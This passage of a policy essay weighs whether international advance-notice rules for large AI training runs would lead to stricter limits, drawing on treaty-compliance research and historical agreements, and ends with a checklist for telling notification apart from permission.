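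A drafter who follows all this advice may end up with a rule that every government accepts because it changes nothing. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, made this objection to scholars who had found that states usually keep their treaties with little enforcement. They compared those scholars to a school board member who sees that an orchestra rarely rehearses and makes few mistakes, and concludes that orchestras don't need rehearsals, when this one may have chosen easier music.

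The "depth" of a treaty is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States are more tempted to cheat on deeper treaties, so those treaties need stronger punishment. In an example with two countries that start with tariffs of 100%, the threat of two rounds of retaliation can support a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't support a cut of more than about 37%.

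By this measure, notice afterwards and 30 days' notice have almost no depth, since developers would train the same models on nearly the same dates. Perfect compliance would be little evidence of whether governments would obey a council that told them to stop. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2022), a broader review of more than 200 studies, doubted the value of treaties that neither govern trade or finance nor contain enforcement mechanisms. That is a reason to favour certification backed by trade. It counts less against a notice rule meant only to prevent surprise, because such a rule can succeed without changing what anyone trains.

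The usual reply is that early notice builds the records and habits that later limits will need. Governments learn to count FLOP in the same way, their officials get to know each other, and a regulator that has read fifty reports can recognize a strange one. A few histories seem to support this:

- European governments agreed in 1975 to announce large military manoeuvres. In 1986 they accepted inspections on their own territory, and in 1990 a treaty capped the tanks that NATO and the Warsaw Pact could keep in Europe. The Helsinki Accords, which contained the 1975 promise, were not legally binding, but *Towards a Workable and Effective Climate Regime* counts them among political agreements that arguably influenced states more than legal ones did.
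- The first international nuclear safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. They now cover whole nuclear industries, as Belfield points out.
- The 1985 convention on the ozone layer required no specific cuts in emissions, but the Montreal Protocol followed two years later.
- States that had joined the World Health Organization's tobacco convention added a protocol against illicit trade in 2012, according to *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*.

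In each case, something other than habit may have led states to accept stricter rules. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and wanted cuts that earlier Soviet leaders had refused. The nuclear safeguards widened after states had agreed to a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs, 1998) attributes much of the American leadership on ozone to chemical companies that had developed substitutes and so had reason to support a ban. These cases are also well-remembered successes. US–Russian launch notices, by contrast, have run since 1988 without becoming stricter, and the American reporting duty of 2023 ended before officials had finished its detailed rules.

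Downs also tested this more directly on fifty environmental agreements. Fourteen had started soft and inclusive, with few specific targets and little enforcement. Seven had started with stricter enforcement among fewer members and admitted others later. The typical soft agreement achieved significantly less than the typical strict one, even after allowing for size, and nearly a third of the soft ones seem to have achieved nothing. Membership of the strict agreements grew by an average of 308%. Depth and enforcement were strongly correlated, at 0.74, across the environmental agreements Downs studied.

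This is the best evidence available on the question, and it suggests that habits alone rarely turn a weak rule into a strong one. But it covers only seven agreements, and states that form a strict club may have wanted to cooperate more in the first place. Pollution is also a poor guide to a technology that armies want. The theoretical paper *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* finds a similar trade-off, in which narrow, deep agreements last longer than broad, shallow ones.

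A drafter who starts with advance notice should not count on stricter rules following. It would be better to start with the few states that can train the largest models than to weaken the rule until nearly every state could sign. The first version should also include what a stricter one would need, such as a common method of counting FLOP, a duty on developers to keep training logs, and a date on which members must meet to consider a waiting period. Governments could then tighten the rule quickly if relations improved or an accident caused widespread alarm.

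Being too open about a plan like Belfield's, which starts with notice and may end with approval, could give a suspicious government a reason to refuse the first step. The rule can partly address this by applying new restrictions only to members that consent to them. That would make the rule slower to strengthen, but without it a government that agreed only to send reports might later be required to ask permission.

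### Signs that a draft has crossed from informing to asking

A draft that uses only the word "notification" may still require permission. A government has probably crossed the line if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

- Does the run have to wait for someone else's act, such as a vote or a letter, and not just for a date?
- If nobody replies, does the state have to keep waiting?
- Can another party restart the clock, for instance by calling the report incomplete?
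- Must consultations end in agreement before the run can start?
- Can others vote to forbid the run, even if it may go ahead when they do nothing?
- Can an outside body lower the FLOP threshold or add new duties without the state's consent?
- Would the state lose chips, markets or a certificate if it went ahead over an objection?
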